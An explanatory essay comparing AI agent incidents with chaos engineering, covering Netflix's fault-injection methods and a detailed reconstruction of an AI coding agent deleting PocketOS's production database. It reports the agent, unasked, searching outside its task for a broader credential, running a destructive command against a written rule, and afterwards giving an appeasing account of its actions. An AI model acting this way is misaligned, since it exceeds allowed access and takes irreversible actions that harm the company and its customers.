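# AI agent errors as fault injection: what agent incidents reveal about organisations, and whether they can be staged safely

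## Chaos engineering, AI agents and the comparison between them

In chaos engineering, engineers test a computer system by deliberately causing small, controlled failures and watching how it responds. An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses actions, carries them out through tools and uses the results to choose what to do next. Companies now let AI agents work on production systems, the live systems that customers or staff depend on, and some agents have caused outages or deleted data there. In May 2026 the engineer Sayali Patil argued that such agents already do chaos engineering, but without its safeguards. If the comparison holds, a company can learn something about itself from an agent's mistake, and it might learn the same thing with less harm by staging the mistake.

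### Why Netflix switched off its own servers

According to IBM's *What is chaos engineering?*, an outage interrupted Netflix's service for three days in 2008. Netflix later moved from its own data centre to Amazon Web Services, which rents out computers over the internet. Each rented machine is virtual, meaning it is a share of a larger physical computer, and it can disappear when a disk fails or a rack loses power. Netflix therefore designed its services so that losing one part would not stop the rest. If the recommendation system went down, customers could still get a general list of popular titles.

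A backup that nobody has used may not work. *The Netflix Simian Army* (Netflix, 2011) illustrates this with a driver who carries a spare tyre but may not know whether it has air in it or how to fit it. The driver could find out by puncturing a tyre in the driveway every Sunday afternoon and practising the change. This is expensive with a car but almost free with rented servers, so Netflix wrote a program, Chaos Monkey, that shut down production servers at random. It ran in the middle of the working day with engineers standing by, so that if a server later failed at three o'clock on a Sunday morning, nobody would notice.

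Ariel Tseitlin, then Netflix's director of cloud solutions, described how Chaos Monkey worked in a 2013 article for ACM Queue. Once an hour, it went through the list of running services, chose machines at random and terminated them. Each service could have its own odds or be excluded entirely. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017) reported in *Chaos Engineering* that the tool was meant to encourage engineers to design services that could survive the loss of a server, and that all of Netflix's engineers had come to do so routinely.

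Netflix later added larger faults. Latency Monkey slowed down messages between services, Chaos Gorilla imitated the loss of one of Amazon's data-centre zones, and a monthly exercise called Chaos Kong imitated the loss of a whole geographic region. Alongside the random shutdowns, Netflix began to run experiments in which engineers predict that the system's normal output will hold, introduce a fault for some users and compare them with the rest. Academics were slow to take this up. In a 2018 talk, *What I've learned doing chaos at Netflix*, the engineer Lorin Hochstein quoted a reviewer who had rejected a workshop proposed for a 2016 software engineering conference, saying that the conference's community should not endorse the subject at all.

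*Principles of Chaos Engineering* (2019) is the field's usual statement of its rules. Its stated aim is to build confidence that a system can withstand turbulent conditions in production, and its method is to find systemic weaknesses before customers run into them. One such weakness is the retry storm, in which many programs repeat a failed request at the same time and overload the recovering service. The document also requires engineers to keep the fallout of an experiment small and contained.

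### Faults, errors, failures and latent conditions

The terms "fault", "error" and "failure" come from older work on dependable computing. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) defined a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or supposed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant for a long time, and many errors never become visible outside the system.

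Basiri and colleagues describe a case, drawn from failures at Netflix, that fits the scheme well. One service requests data from another through a cache, a store of recent answers. The second service has a momentary problem and returns an error message, which the cache wrongly stores as a good answer. Every later request gets that error message, even after the second service has recovered. The flaw in the cache is a dormant fault, the bad entry is an error, and the failure occurs when the wrong answers reach users. The momentary problem is also a fault, but it comes from outside the cache and would have passed in seconds if the cache had been sound.

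Avižienis and colleagues turned this last point into a general rule that an external fault can harm a system only if the system already contains a vulnerability, an internal fault that allows the external one to cause harm. People usually call an agent's wrong action an error, but in Avižienis and colleagues' vocabulary it is a fault with respect to the database or server it affects. This is the reason for comparing it with fault injection, the deliberate introduction of faults into a system to see how it responds.

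James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, drew a similar distinction for organisations. His *Human error* (2000) separates active failures, the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with a patient or a machine, from latent conditions, which arise from decisions by designers, managers and writers of procedures and may lie dormant for years. *Latent Error (or Latent Condition)*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, gives the example of a nurse who makes an active failure by programming a drip pump wrongly. The latent condition is that the hospital had bought several different types of pump, which made such a mistake more likely.

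Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. An accident happens only when holes in several slices briefly line up. The practical advice is to work on latent conditions, which an organisation can find and repair before anything happens, because nobody can foresee the exact form of the next active failure. Reason compared latent conditions to swamps and active failures to the mosquitoes that breed there, which keep coming however many one swats.

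Chaos engineers look for similar weaknesses in software. The term "latent weakness" can cover both a dormant fault in a program and a latent condition in a company, but the two call for different search methods. Reason's list of latent conditions includes understaffing, fatigue and time pressure, and shutting down a server at random during a well-staffed working day is a poor way to find any of them.

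### What an AI agent can do inside a company

An ordinary chatbot produces text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, whereas an agent takes actions itself. A coding agent on an engineer's computer typically runs with that engineer's own file permissions and credentials (the passwords and digital keys that open other systems). Docker, a company that sells tools for isolating programs, says that nothing stands between the model's decision and the execution of the command. An agent that looks after servers can restart services, redirect traffic, add or remove machines and change settings. Other agents send emails to customers, and an agent connected to a company's payment or trading systems can move money.

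Some of these actions cannot be undone. Vanlightly's *Remediation* gives the example of an email that the wrong person has already read. A deleted server can be recovered if someone backed it up, but otherwise it may be lost permanently.

An agent can also have more access than its documented permissions suggest. Jeremy Crane, founder of the software company PocketOS, was using Anthropic's model Claude for a task in a test environment when the agent ran into an obstacle. It searched for another credential, found one that gave access to the production system, and deleted the company's production database and its backups. The deletion took less than ten seconds, according to O'Reilly's *When an Agent Deletes the Production Database*, and the hosting company later recovered the data.

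### Patil's comparison

Patil, who has worked on infrastructure automation at Cisco and Splunk, made the comparison in a guest article for VentureBeat about remediation agents, which detect trouble in a company's systems and try to fix it. Before starting a chaos experiment, an engineer looks at the dashboards, checks how quickly the service is using up the amount of failure the company has agreed to tolerate, and asks whether the systems the service depends on are stable. Patil concedes that this judgement is imperfect and often intuitive. But a remediation agent, in Patil's account, acts without making it, and the action is itself "a chaos event".

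In the article's main example, an agent detects that one service has become slow and restarts the group of servers behind it, a reasonable step given the information it has. Three other services are handling peak traffic at the time. A pool of database connections that they all share is 87% full, and a database is rebuilding an index in the background. The restart sends many waiting programs back to the recovering service at once, and the slowdown becomes a chain of outages. No earlier chaos experiment had tried that combination, and no one had considered that the agent could cause it.

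Patil presents this as a pattern seen at first hand but names no company and gives no date or records, so the account illustrates a mechanism but cannot show how common it is. The article's only incident statistic, a 21% rise in reported AI incidents from 2024 to 2025, covers AI incidents in general. Patil argues that the true number of agent-caused outages is hidden because companies file them as restarts or slowdowns, which is plausible but also makes the claim hard to check. Patil also has a stake in the subject. The article mentions a patent filing on "intent-based chaos engineering", and in *Chaos Engineering Has a Blind Spot. Agentic AI Lives in It* (2026) Patil reports holding the US patent. The remedy proposed in the guest article, a running budget of how much stress a system can absorb, belongs to the same line of work.

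The contrast between the careful engineer and the heedless agent is also too simple, because no engineer checked a dashboard before each of Chaos Monkey's hourly shutdowns. People had set limits in advance: it ran only during working hours, caused only one kind of fault, and came with a way to opt out. Tseitlin even called the monkeys "autonomous agents really". But Tseitlin also gave a rule that makes Patil's case stronger than Patil made it. Any automation that causes further failure has to stop during a real outage, because it would weaken a system that is already unhealthy, and a remediation agent starts work during such an outage.

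### Other people's versions

Most research that joins the two fields takes the opposite approach to Patil's guest article, in that researchers inject faults into an agent's surroundings and measure how well the agent copes. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) does this with failing tools and interfaces, and *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) with corrupted communication among several agents. Patil proposed a similar test for agents to pass before release in a VentureBeat article, *Intent-based chaos testing is designed for when AI behaves confidently and wrongly* (2026), a few weeks before the DZone piece on blind spots. In *ChaosEater*, Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajiri (2025) built a system in which language models design and run the chaos experiments. None of this work treats the agent's own mistake as the fault under study.

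The O'Reilly article on PocketOS is closer to Patil's idea, though it does not use the language of chaos engineering. It calls AI "an amplifier of existing issues". The credential gave far too much access, had no expiry date, and was stored on a disk where the agent could read it. A person could have made the same mistake, but more slowly and with more chances to notice. Yet according to the article, a narrower credential would not have been a complete fix, since the agent had a limited one and went looking for one with more access.

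Companies have their own reasons to blame incidents on existing weaknesses. After a series of outages, Amazon said that only one of them involved AI, and that the cause of that one was not the AI but systems that had let a user's error spread further than it should have. Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents prepared for a meeting had at first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, and that the reference had disappeared before the meeting. Reason observed that managers gain by blaming an accident on an individual. A company that both sells AI tools and runs its own systems with them may gain by blaming the wider system, so this explanation needs the same scrutiny as any other account of blame.

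A direct rebuttal of Patil is hard to find. In a December 2025 presentation, *When AI Agents Misbehave*, the resilience engineer David Woods warned that the present course was heading towards "safety and systems engineering malpractice", but he was criticising how companies deploy agents, not the comparison with chaos engineering. The better objections come from chaos engineering's own rules, two of which an agent breaks when it deletes a database. Meiklejohn (2022) pointed out in *What is Chaos Engineering?* that engineers have to know which kinds of event they are introducing, and that they do not run experiments they already know will hurt the service.

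### Three claims inside the comparison

The comparison contains three separate claims, and they need different evidence.

**Agent incidents reveal latent weaknesses.** This claim is nearly true by definition if, as Avižienis and colleagues hold, an outside fault can do harm only where a vulnerability lets it in. A version worth testing would say that the incident exposed a particular flaw which the company had overlooked, and which a tired engineer or a burst of traffic could also have triggered. That is harder to show with agents, because they are often part of the system they damage. A manager who gives an agent wide access has created a latent condition in Reason's sense, so an incident may reveal only a weakness that the company introduced with the agent.

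**Agent incidents amount to experiments.** This claim is harder to establish, because an experiment has a prediction and something to compare the result with, and a chaos experiment also has limits on the damage. Companies can learn from events that have none of these. Reason counted near misses among the "free lessons" that an organisation wastes if its staff do not report them. But it is unclear whether an unplanned incident can support the firmer conclusions about cause that people draw from experiments.

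**People can stage agent errors on purpose, and do it safely.** Two related cases offer some encouraging evidence. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a production agent system whose operators deliberately break its rules to see whether the alarms go off. They started doing this after finding that 67 of their automatic checks had been running empty commands for months. Ken Imoto, an engineer, had Claude design four chaos experiments for a test copy of a system, with two separate locks to keep them away from production. Imoto's *I Let Claude Design 4 Chaos Experiments via MCP* reports that the fourth experiment took the copy down and exposed a six-month-old bug. In both cases people chose the faults or supervised the choice, and the damage stayed on machines they controlled. But an agent that sends emails or makes payments can affect people outside the company, who have not agreed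 to take part in a test.

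## How a chaos experiment is run and measured

Netflix's bookmarks service records where each viewer stopped watching, so that a film can resume at the right minute. The service is not essential, and if it fails, films should start from the beginning. For that to happen, the program that requests the bookmark has to detect the failure and fall back on a default. Like the spare tyre in Netflix's comparison, this fallback code is rarely used. Basiri and colleagues use the bookmarks service to explain how engineers can test whether the code works before they need it.

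### The four steps

In *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, an experiment starts with a definition of the steady state, a measurable output that shows the system is working normally. Netflix uses the number of video streams that start each second, which rises and falls predictably over the day, so engineers can recognise an unusual dip. An online shop might count completed purchases. Both measures reflect what users experience. Processor load would be a poor choice because a processor can be very busy while viewers notice nothing. Engineers still watch such internal figures and may end an experiment early because of them.

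The second step is to predict that the steady state will continue, both in an experimental group that is exposed to the fault and in a control group that is not. For bookmarks, this means predicting that viewers without the service will start about as many streams as viewers with it. A more useful prediction also names the mechanism that should protect the system. *Chaos Engineering in under 2 minutes* (Eliot, 2023) gives an example for a website that runs on several rented servers. The prediction is that if one server fails, the load balancer, which distributes requests, will send them only to the healthy servers while a replacement starts, and server errors will rise by less than 0.01%. This prediction can be wrong even if customers notice nothing, for instance if the replacement never starts.

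Engineers then introduce the fault and look for a difference between the two groups, trying to disprove their own prediction. If they find one, they have a weakness to repair. Otherwise, they can be somewhat more confident in the system, but only against the fault they tried. Netflix learned about this limit from a service whose failure the rest of the system had handled well in an experiment. The injected fault had imitated a service that returns errors. In a later incident, none of the service's servers appeared in the directory that other programs use to find them, and the tool could not imitate that kind of failure.

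### The five principles

Basiri and colleagues originally set out four principles for designing experiments, and *Principles of Chaos Engineering* now has five:

1. Make the prediction about the steady state.
2. Choose a range of faults that could really happen.
3. Experiment on the live system.
4. Let software repeat the experiments all the time.
5. Keep the blast radius small. The term means everything that a fault can damage before someone stops it.

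Past outages are an obvious source of realistic faults. Sometimes engineers have to simulate the event. Netflix cannot switch off one of Amazon's regions, so in a Chaos Kong exercise its engineers redirect a region's traffic elsewhere as if the region had failed. Automating experiments matters because their results go out of date. Netflix's engineers change code and settings in production hundreds of times a day, and any of those changes can invalidate an earlier result.

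The fifth principle, containing an experiment's impact, was added after the original four. In *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!*, Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues (2025) compared those four with 50 texts by practitioners and had to add a separate category for containment. Before it became a principle, Basiri and colleagues were already reducing risk by making a service appear broken to only some users.

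### Why engineers prefer production

Netflix experiments on its live system, even though a test copy would put no customers at risk, partly because it could not build a full copy of a system with thousands of servers and millions of subscribers. Even if it could, Basiri and colleagues would still want experiments in production, because no copy reproduces everything. Simulated customers behave differently from real ones, and a copy may have different network settings.

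Many important weaknesses also lie between services. In one failure at Netflix, an overloaded server answers more and more slowly, while a program that depends on it keeps adding requests to a waiting list with no maximum length. The list eventually uses up the program's memory, and the program fails too. Testing the server or the program alone would not reveal the problem, and a test copy of the system with light traffic might never fill the list.

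These arguments work well for a system like Netflix's, where a failed request usually means that someone has to press play again. They are weaker where a mistake is expensive or permanent, and many companies do not follow the principle. Gremlin, which sells chaos engineering tools, reports in *State of Chaos Engineering* that 34% of respondents to its 2021 survey ran experiments in production. *Chaos Engineering: A Multi-Vocal Literature Review* (2024) includes "production-like" environments in its definition of the field. It recommends them for experiments that are too risky to run live, to complement experiments in production rather than replace them.

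### Netflix's automated platform

Netflix built the Chaos Automation Platform (ChAP) to let engineers run controlled experiments on live traffic. *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (Basiri, Blohowiak and colleagues, 2017), an early description of ChAP, gives the example of a fictional engineer testing what happens when the service that arranges rows of film titles stops working. For half an hour, the platform sends 0.15% of requests to a control group of servers and another 0.15% to an experimental group, where every call to the service fails. The remaining 99.7% of requests are unaffected.

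*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes the mature version in detail, again using bookmarks as the example. The program that calls the bookmarks service runs on a cluster of 180 servers. ChAP creates two small copies of this cluster, the baseline and the canary, with two servers each. The program that receives all incoming requests then picks 1% of active users at random for the baseline and another 1% for the canary, and labels their requests so that they reach the right copy. Requests in the canary group carry a second label, which makes any call to bookmarks return an error. The bookmarks service keeps running normally for everyone else.

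The baseline and the canary are equally small and equally new, so the fault is the only planned difference between them. The 180 ordinary servers would be a less reliable comparison because they belong to a much larger cluster and have been running for longer, and either difference could affect the measurements.

Netflix's main monitoring system has reliable data only after about five minutes, which is too slow if viewers are losing their service. ChAP therefore also counts successful and failed video starts in both groups every second, and stops the experiment automatically if the damage to customers looks excessive. This check is crude. After the experiment ends, a separate tool does a proper statistical comparison of the two groups.

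ChAP runs experiments only on weekdays between nine and five. Together, the experiments in progress may affect at most 5% of the traffic in any one region. ChAP also does not run experiments while engineers are moving traffic out of a troubled region, because its assumptions about the flow of requests may not hold.

At first, Netflix expected its teams to design their own experiments, but few teams used the platform regularly. The platform's developers then wrote Monocle, a program that generates experiments automatically. It examines which services depend on which others, prioritises the most important connections and tries three faults on them: a failure, a delay just short of the time limit for a reply, and a delay just beyond it. It skips any experiment that looks unsafe, for instance because the calling program has no fallback. The developers accepted that this approach would try fewer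 faults than an engineer who knew the service well could have considered.

One experiment added about 900 milliseconds of delay to a call. The calling program could make only a limited number of these calls at once, and soon all of them were waiting for a response. It rejected further calls and served the fallback to everyone for a while, including users whose requests might have succeeded. The time limit on the call was far longer than the service normally needed, and shortening it solved the problem. Other experiments showed that some services mattered more to the business than their owners had intended.

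### A worked example

Suppose an online shop receives 1,000,000 requests in half an hour. Its engineers send 5,000 of them, chosen at random, to a control group and another 5,000 to an experimental group in which they make the recommendation service fail. They predict that customers will still be able to load their pages. In the control group 25 requests fail, and in the experimental group 75 fail.

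The failure rates are 0.5% and 1.5%. Two groups would rarely have exactly the same number of failures even without a fault, so the engineers need to know how large a difference chance could produce. The usual measure is the standard error, the typical size of the random variation in a result. When failures are rare and independent of each other, the standard error of the difference between two counts is roughly the square root of their sum:

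√(25 + 75) = 10

The observed difference is 75 − 25 = 50 failures, or five standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than once in a million experiments, so the prediction was wrong and the shop has found a weakness.

The experiment caused about 50 extra failures. If the engineers had switched off the recommendation service for everyone, the failure rate would have risen by the same one percentage point across all 1,000,000 requests, causing about 10,000 extra failures. They would also have had no control group, and would have needed to compare the result with an earlier period that might have differed in other ways.

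Exposing even fewer customers would cost less, but the evidence weakens as well:

| Requests in each group | Expected failures, control and experiment | Difference in standard errors | Extra failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.5 and 7.5 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 5,000 | 25 and 75 | 5 | 50 |
| 50,000 | 250 and 750 | 15.8 | 500 |

The number of requests harmed grows in proportion to the size of the groups, but the strength of the evidence grows only with the square root of that size. With 500 requests in each group, the engineers could easily mistake the effect of the weakness for chance. The effect is already clear at 5,000, so using 50,000 would harm ten times as many requests just to confirm it.

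A stop condition, a threshold at which the experiment must end, protects against a fault that turns out much worse than expected. Suppose the shop's engineers set theirs at 40 more failures in the experimental group than in the control group, and the fault makes every request in the experimental group fail. Requests arrive there at a little under three per second, so the experiment would reach the threshold after about 15 seconds. ChAP needs its once-a-second counter because, with monitoring data that was five minutes old, more than 800 requests would fail before anyone saw the first failure.

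The arithmetic assumes that requests fail independently, which was often untrue at Netflix. Basiri and colleagues found that one faulty device that kept trying to play a video could push up the error count of its whole group. If such a device landed in the canary group by chance, the experiment could appear to have caused the errors. Checking every second also makes it more likely that the error count will cross the stop threshold by chance. The team had to raise that threshold substantially, which reduced false alarms but means that a real problem has to do more damage before ChAP reacts.

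Conversely, an experiment can miss a weakness that affects only a small group of customers. Suppose the fault in the example breaks the shop only on one old model of phone, which sends one request in every thousand. About five of the 5,000 experimental requests would come from that phone, and five extra failures would be too few to distinguish from random variation. Yet in full traffic, the same weakness would cause about 1,000 failures and shut out every owner of the phone. Netflix could have put a larger share of such customers into its experiments, but was reluctant because those customers would bear more of the risk.

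Even when the statistical result was clear, an engineer on the platform team had to check whether each apparent weakness was genuine before reporting it to the service's owners. Basiri and colleagues call this work time-consuming and tedious. Hochstein also told the 2018 audience that the length of an experiment, the amount of traffic and the stop thresholds all needed a lot of tuning.

### When an experiment spreads

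Splitting the traffic limits which users are directly exposed to the fault, but both groups still share databases, networks and other services with everyone else. A fault in one group can therefore overload a system that everyone uses. In *Minimize Blast Radius*, a chapter of an O'Reilly book on chaos engineering, Netflix's engineers admit that some of their experiments were meant to affect a small percentage of users, but cascading failures harmed more people and forced an emergency stop. They don't give the number of such experiments or of the users affected. They say that being able to halt the experiments prevented a much larger crisis. The chapter also mentions that a resilience exercise triggered the Chernobyl disaster.

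The size of the experimental group is therefore only an estimate of the blast radius, and it is least reliable when the experiment finds an unknown connection between services. If the fault spills over and slows down the control group too, the difference between the groups shrinks, and the experiment looks safer than it is. Engineers need to watch the whole system and be able to stop the fault quickly, however few people they meant to expose.

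### Does chaos engineering reduce outages?

There is good evidence that chaos experiments find real weaknesses. At Netflix, for example, they found wrongly set time limits. An engineer can confirm such a flaw by fixing it and repeating the experiment. It is much harder to show that these experiments reduce a company's outages.

Advocates' figures come mainly from Gremlin, a chaos engineering company. Its survey found that teams which often ran experiments had availability above 99.9%, or less than nine hours of downtime a year. InfoQ's *Gremlin Releases State of Chaos Engineering 2021 Report* (2021) reports a positive correlation between experiments and availability, based on more than 400 respondents and Gremlin's own product data. But teams with good monitoring, spare time and skilled engineers are more likely to try chaos engineering, and would probably have fewer outages anyway. People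 who answer Gremlin's survey may also be unusually keen on the practice. And companies with frequent outages may not dare to experiment at all, which would produce the same correlation.

*Chaos Engineering: A Multi-Vocal Literature Review* covers 96 sources. About half are academic, and most of those propose new tools or techniques. The review lists many benefits for organisations, including less downtime and quicker recovery, but it took these from the sources' claims and did not measure them. It also found little empirical research on how companies adopt the practice. Fossati and colleagues analysed 50 texts, 32 of which came from vendors' websites.

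*Chaos Engineering in the Wild* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2025), a later study by several of the same researchers, examined 1,275 public code repositories that use chaos engineering tools. As the researchers acknowledge, public code can show which faults people prepare but not what happened to their services afterwards. About 45% of the faults disturbed the network and 30% shut down machines, while fewer than 3% affected the application itself. When an AI agent deletes the wrong database, it issues a valid command to a healthy system, an error that does not closely resemble any of these faults. Even strong evidence that chaos engineering prevents outages would therefore not apply directly to staged agent errors.

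Netflix's own reports have a different weakness, because the people who built the platform also judged its results. They describe the flaws they found but don't estimate how many outages they prevented. Some of the benefit also came without an experiment, as when Monocle showed the settings of different services on one screen and engineers noticed several inconsistent time limits just by looking. *ROI of Chaos Engineering* (Rosenthal and Jones, 2020) quotes the engineer John Allspaw's remark that "No one tells the story of the incident that didn't happen", and calls proof of business value one of the hardest parts of running a chaos engineering programme.

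A company could better estimate how chaos experiments affect serious outages by running them regularly on a random selection of its services, leaving similar services alone, and counting the serious outages in both groups over a year or more. It would need many services because serious outages are rare. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to believe that chaos experiments reveal weaknesses worth repairing, but the size of their effect on outages is unknown.

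### The parts that make a fault an experiment

Practitioners' own warnings give an idea of what commonly goes wrong. Of the 96 sources in the literature review, 33 touch on experiments without proper planning, clear goals or a baseline, and 27 on neglected safety mechanisms such as a tested way to undo the fault. An engineer who wants to learn from a deliberate fault, and to limit the harm, needs five things:

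- **A prediction.** Before the fault begins, the engineer states which measurable output should stay normal and why. Otherwise almost any outcome can look expected afterwards.
- **A control.** A comparable group runs at the same time without the fault. Chaos Monkey's random shutdowns had no such group, so they could expose a fragile service but could not separate a small effect from ordinary variation.
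- **Limited exposure.** Only as many users or machines meet the fault as the engineer needs to detect a difference that matters.
- **A stop condition.** The engineer chooses a threshold in advance, measures it quickly enough to act on it, and has a working way to remove the fault.
- **A recorded result.** The record includes the fault, the prediction, what happened and what the team changed, so that someone can repeat the experiment after the repair. Monocle enforces part of this: after an experiment reveals a possible weakness, it will not run that experiment again until a person has looked at the result.

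## Two agent incidents traced from first error to damage

Nobody planned either incident, so nobody had written down a prediction or set up a control group. To find the causes, outsiders have to compare public statements with each other and with technical documentation, and most of the statements come from companies with money or reputation at stake. The public record is fairly good for the deletion at PocketOS and much poorer for the interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS).

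### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 it rented its servers from Railway, a hosting company, and used Anysphere's coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its founder, Crane, described the incident in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

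According to Crane, the agent hit a credential mismatch in staging, PocketOS's test environment. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a rented disk that can hold a database, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. To do this it needed a token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web addresses for its services.

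The agent then sent one command to Railway's API (application programming interface), through which programs give it instructions. The command contained the token, an instruction to delete a volume and the volume's ID. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, and the backups that PocketOS could see disappeared with it. Crane says this took nine seconds. Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by the engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab, reproduces the same command, so the two companies agree about this step.

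It is less certain why the agent chose to delete anything. When Crane asked, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. Crane calls this a confession, but the agent wrote it afterwards, in reply to an angry user, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes that agents sometimes try to appease the people they work for. The agent also said it had broken a written rule against destructive commands, but the rule it quoted was about git, a program that tracks versions of code, and did not mention databases or hosting companies.

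### The two days that followed

Within ten minutes, Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X. Cooper replied that such a deletion should not have been possible. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

PocketOS meanwhile restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people came to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Customers who had recently signed up were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

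Railway recovered the data on Sunday. According to both Crane and Cooper, the recovery took 30 minutes once the two were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, ABC News). Most of the two-day wait was therefore not spent restoring the database. Crane told ABC that Cooper had stepped in as soon as he found out, which is hard to reconcile with Cooper's earlier reply on X.

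The deletion happened on Friday 24 April, though reports differ on the date. Crane's post, published on the 25th, places it "yesterday afternoon" and adds that more than 30 hours had passed, which rules out the same day. Live Science also gives the 24th. Leib calls Sunday "the day after the initial incident", which would put the deletion on Saturday 25 April.

The 30-hour figure has also caused confusion, because it is the time from the deletion to Crane's post, not the length of the disruption. The OECD incident database entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss but does not mention the recovery. According to its label, the entry was written by an AI system. Anyone using such entries to measure the harm agents do would underestimate the length of this disruption and overestimate PocketOS's permanent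 data loss.

### Tokens and backups

Crane and Railway disagree about how much choice PocketOS had over the token's powers. Crane writes that Railway gave no warning that a token made for web addresses could also delete production data, and that every Railway token is "effectively root", or able to do anything. Abdelwahab replies that PocketOS's token had the broadest of several scopes and that "the right scope existed", but he concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious.

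The documentation supports each of them in part. Railway's *Public API* describes three types of token. Account tokens cover everything a user owns, workspace tokens cover one team's resources, and project tokens work in only one environment. Crane was therefore wrong to say that Railway could not limit a token to one environment. But none of the three types limits what a program may do within the area its token covers. If the web addresses belonged to the production system, PocketOS would have needed a token for production, and even a project token might have let the agent delete the production volume. In a later forum thread, *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, dimau asked for a read-only token, and another user answered that Railway had none.

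The dispute about backups is partly about what counts as a backup. Crane says that Railway kept PocketOS's backups in the same volume as the data, so one deletion removed both. Abdelwahab says that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer. Yet Railway still warns on its documentation page *Backups* that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups", and explains in another guide that backups do not protect against deletion of the volume itself.

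Both accounts can be true if PocketOS lost every recent copy it could reach while Railway still held one. Neither Abdelwahab nor Cooper says which copy Railway used. A copy that only the hosting company can restore helps a customer only if the company's staff know about it and offer it quickly.

### What was already wrong

At least seven weaknesses existed before the agent started its task:

1. The token could do far more than PocketOS needed.
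2. It was long-lived, and the agent could read the file that held it.
3. Railway's API carried out the deletion of a production volume without asking for confirmation.
4. Customers who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, the web page for managing servers by hand, could undo it for 48 hours. Customers who used the API could not.
5. Deleting a volume also cut the customer off from its backups, and PocketOS had no recent copy elsewhere.
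6. Railway had a way to recover the data, but for more than a day could not tell Crane so.
7. The rules against destructive commands were only text that the model read. No other program enforced them.

Railway already knew that volumes deleted through its API could not be restored. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, a customer with two conflicting volumes deleted the wrong one with the same API command. In *Postgress volume lost*, the customer, antjanlaban (2026), asked whether Railway could recover the production data. A Railway employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour period applied only to the dashboard. In an older thread, *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, tlonny worried that accidentally wiping the production volume would also delete its backups. Other users suggested keeping a copy elsewhere, but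 nobody could point to a built-in protection.

The deletion on 13 April is important evidence for the claim that agent incidents reveal latent weaknesses. The customer does not mention an agent. If a person sent that command, the third, fourth and fifth weaknesses could already cause serious harm without AI, and Railway could have learned about them from an ordinary human mistake. The employee's answer shows that these weaknesses were hardly hidden from Railway. The PocketOS incident revealed them to Crane and to the millions of people who saw the post. For Railway, it mainly made an existing problem urgent, although Cooper told ABC that the improvements were already in development.

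### What the agent contributed

The agent began with a login problem in a test environment and ended up deleting a production database. Most scripts would have stopped with an error when their credentials failed. The agent instead chose a destructive fix, looked outside its task for a token and used it without checking what the volume contained. Information Age reports that when critics said PocketOS had given the agent too much access, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it".

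The customer on 13 April was repairing a production database and meant to delete one of its volumes, but picked the wrong one. The agent, by contrast, had no task in production. Railway's weaknesses explain why a mistaken deletion did so much damage and was so hard to undo, but not why the agent attempted one.

We can learn little about the agent from the nine seconds, because the same command would have run just as quickly for a person. Railway argues that people hesitate before a dangerous command and agents do not. That may be true on average, but hesitation did not stop the customer who deleted the wrong volume. The better chances to stop came earlier, when the agent ran into the login problem and when it found a token meant for something else.

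We can't rerun the incident with each cause removed in turn, but we can estimate roughly what would have changed. With a 48-hour undo, PocketOS could have reversed the deletion on Friday afternoon. If the token had worked only for web addresses, this command would have failed, though the agent might have kept searching. If the agent had reported the login problem and waited, the seven weaknesses would not have mattered that day, but they would have remained in place for the next mistake.

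### Railway's repairs

Railway's *Changelog #0288*, published on 1 May, announced that customers could now undo volume deletions made through the API for 48 hours, as they already could in the dashboard. Abdelwahab also reported that Railway had delayed the deletion of the backups themselves. Crane had asked for five changes across the industry, and Railway's response covers some of them better than others:

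| Crane's request | Railway's response |
|---|---|
| A confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself | Railway added an undo, but announced no confirmation step for the API |
| Tokens limited by action, environment and resource | Railway promised to make the existing choices clearer |
| Backups stored away from the data they protect | Railway delayed the deletion of backups and pointed to its offsite copies |
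| Published promises about recovery times | Railway announced none |
| Safeguards that do not depend on the model obeying its instructions | The 48-hour delay works whatever the model does |

The undo is probably the most valuable of these changes because it helps against mistakes by agents, people and faulty scripts, and nobody has to foresee how the next mistake will happen. But Abdelwahab goes too far in writing that "this issue can't happen moving forward". An agent with a similar token could presumably still take a production database offline, and the customer would have to notice within 48 hours to undo it. The forum user who told dimau that Railway had no read-only tokens recommended written instructions telling the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, but PocketOS had also relied on written rules.

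### Thirteen hours at AWS

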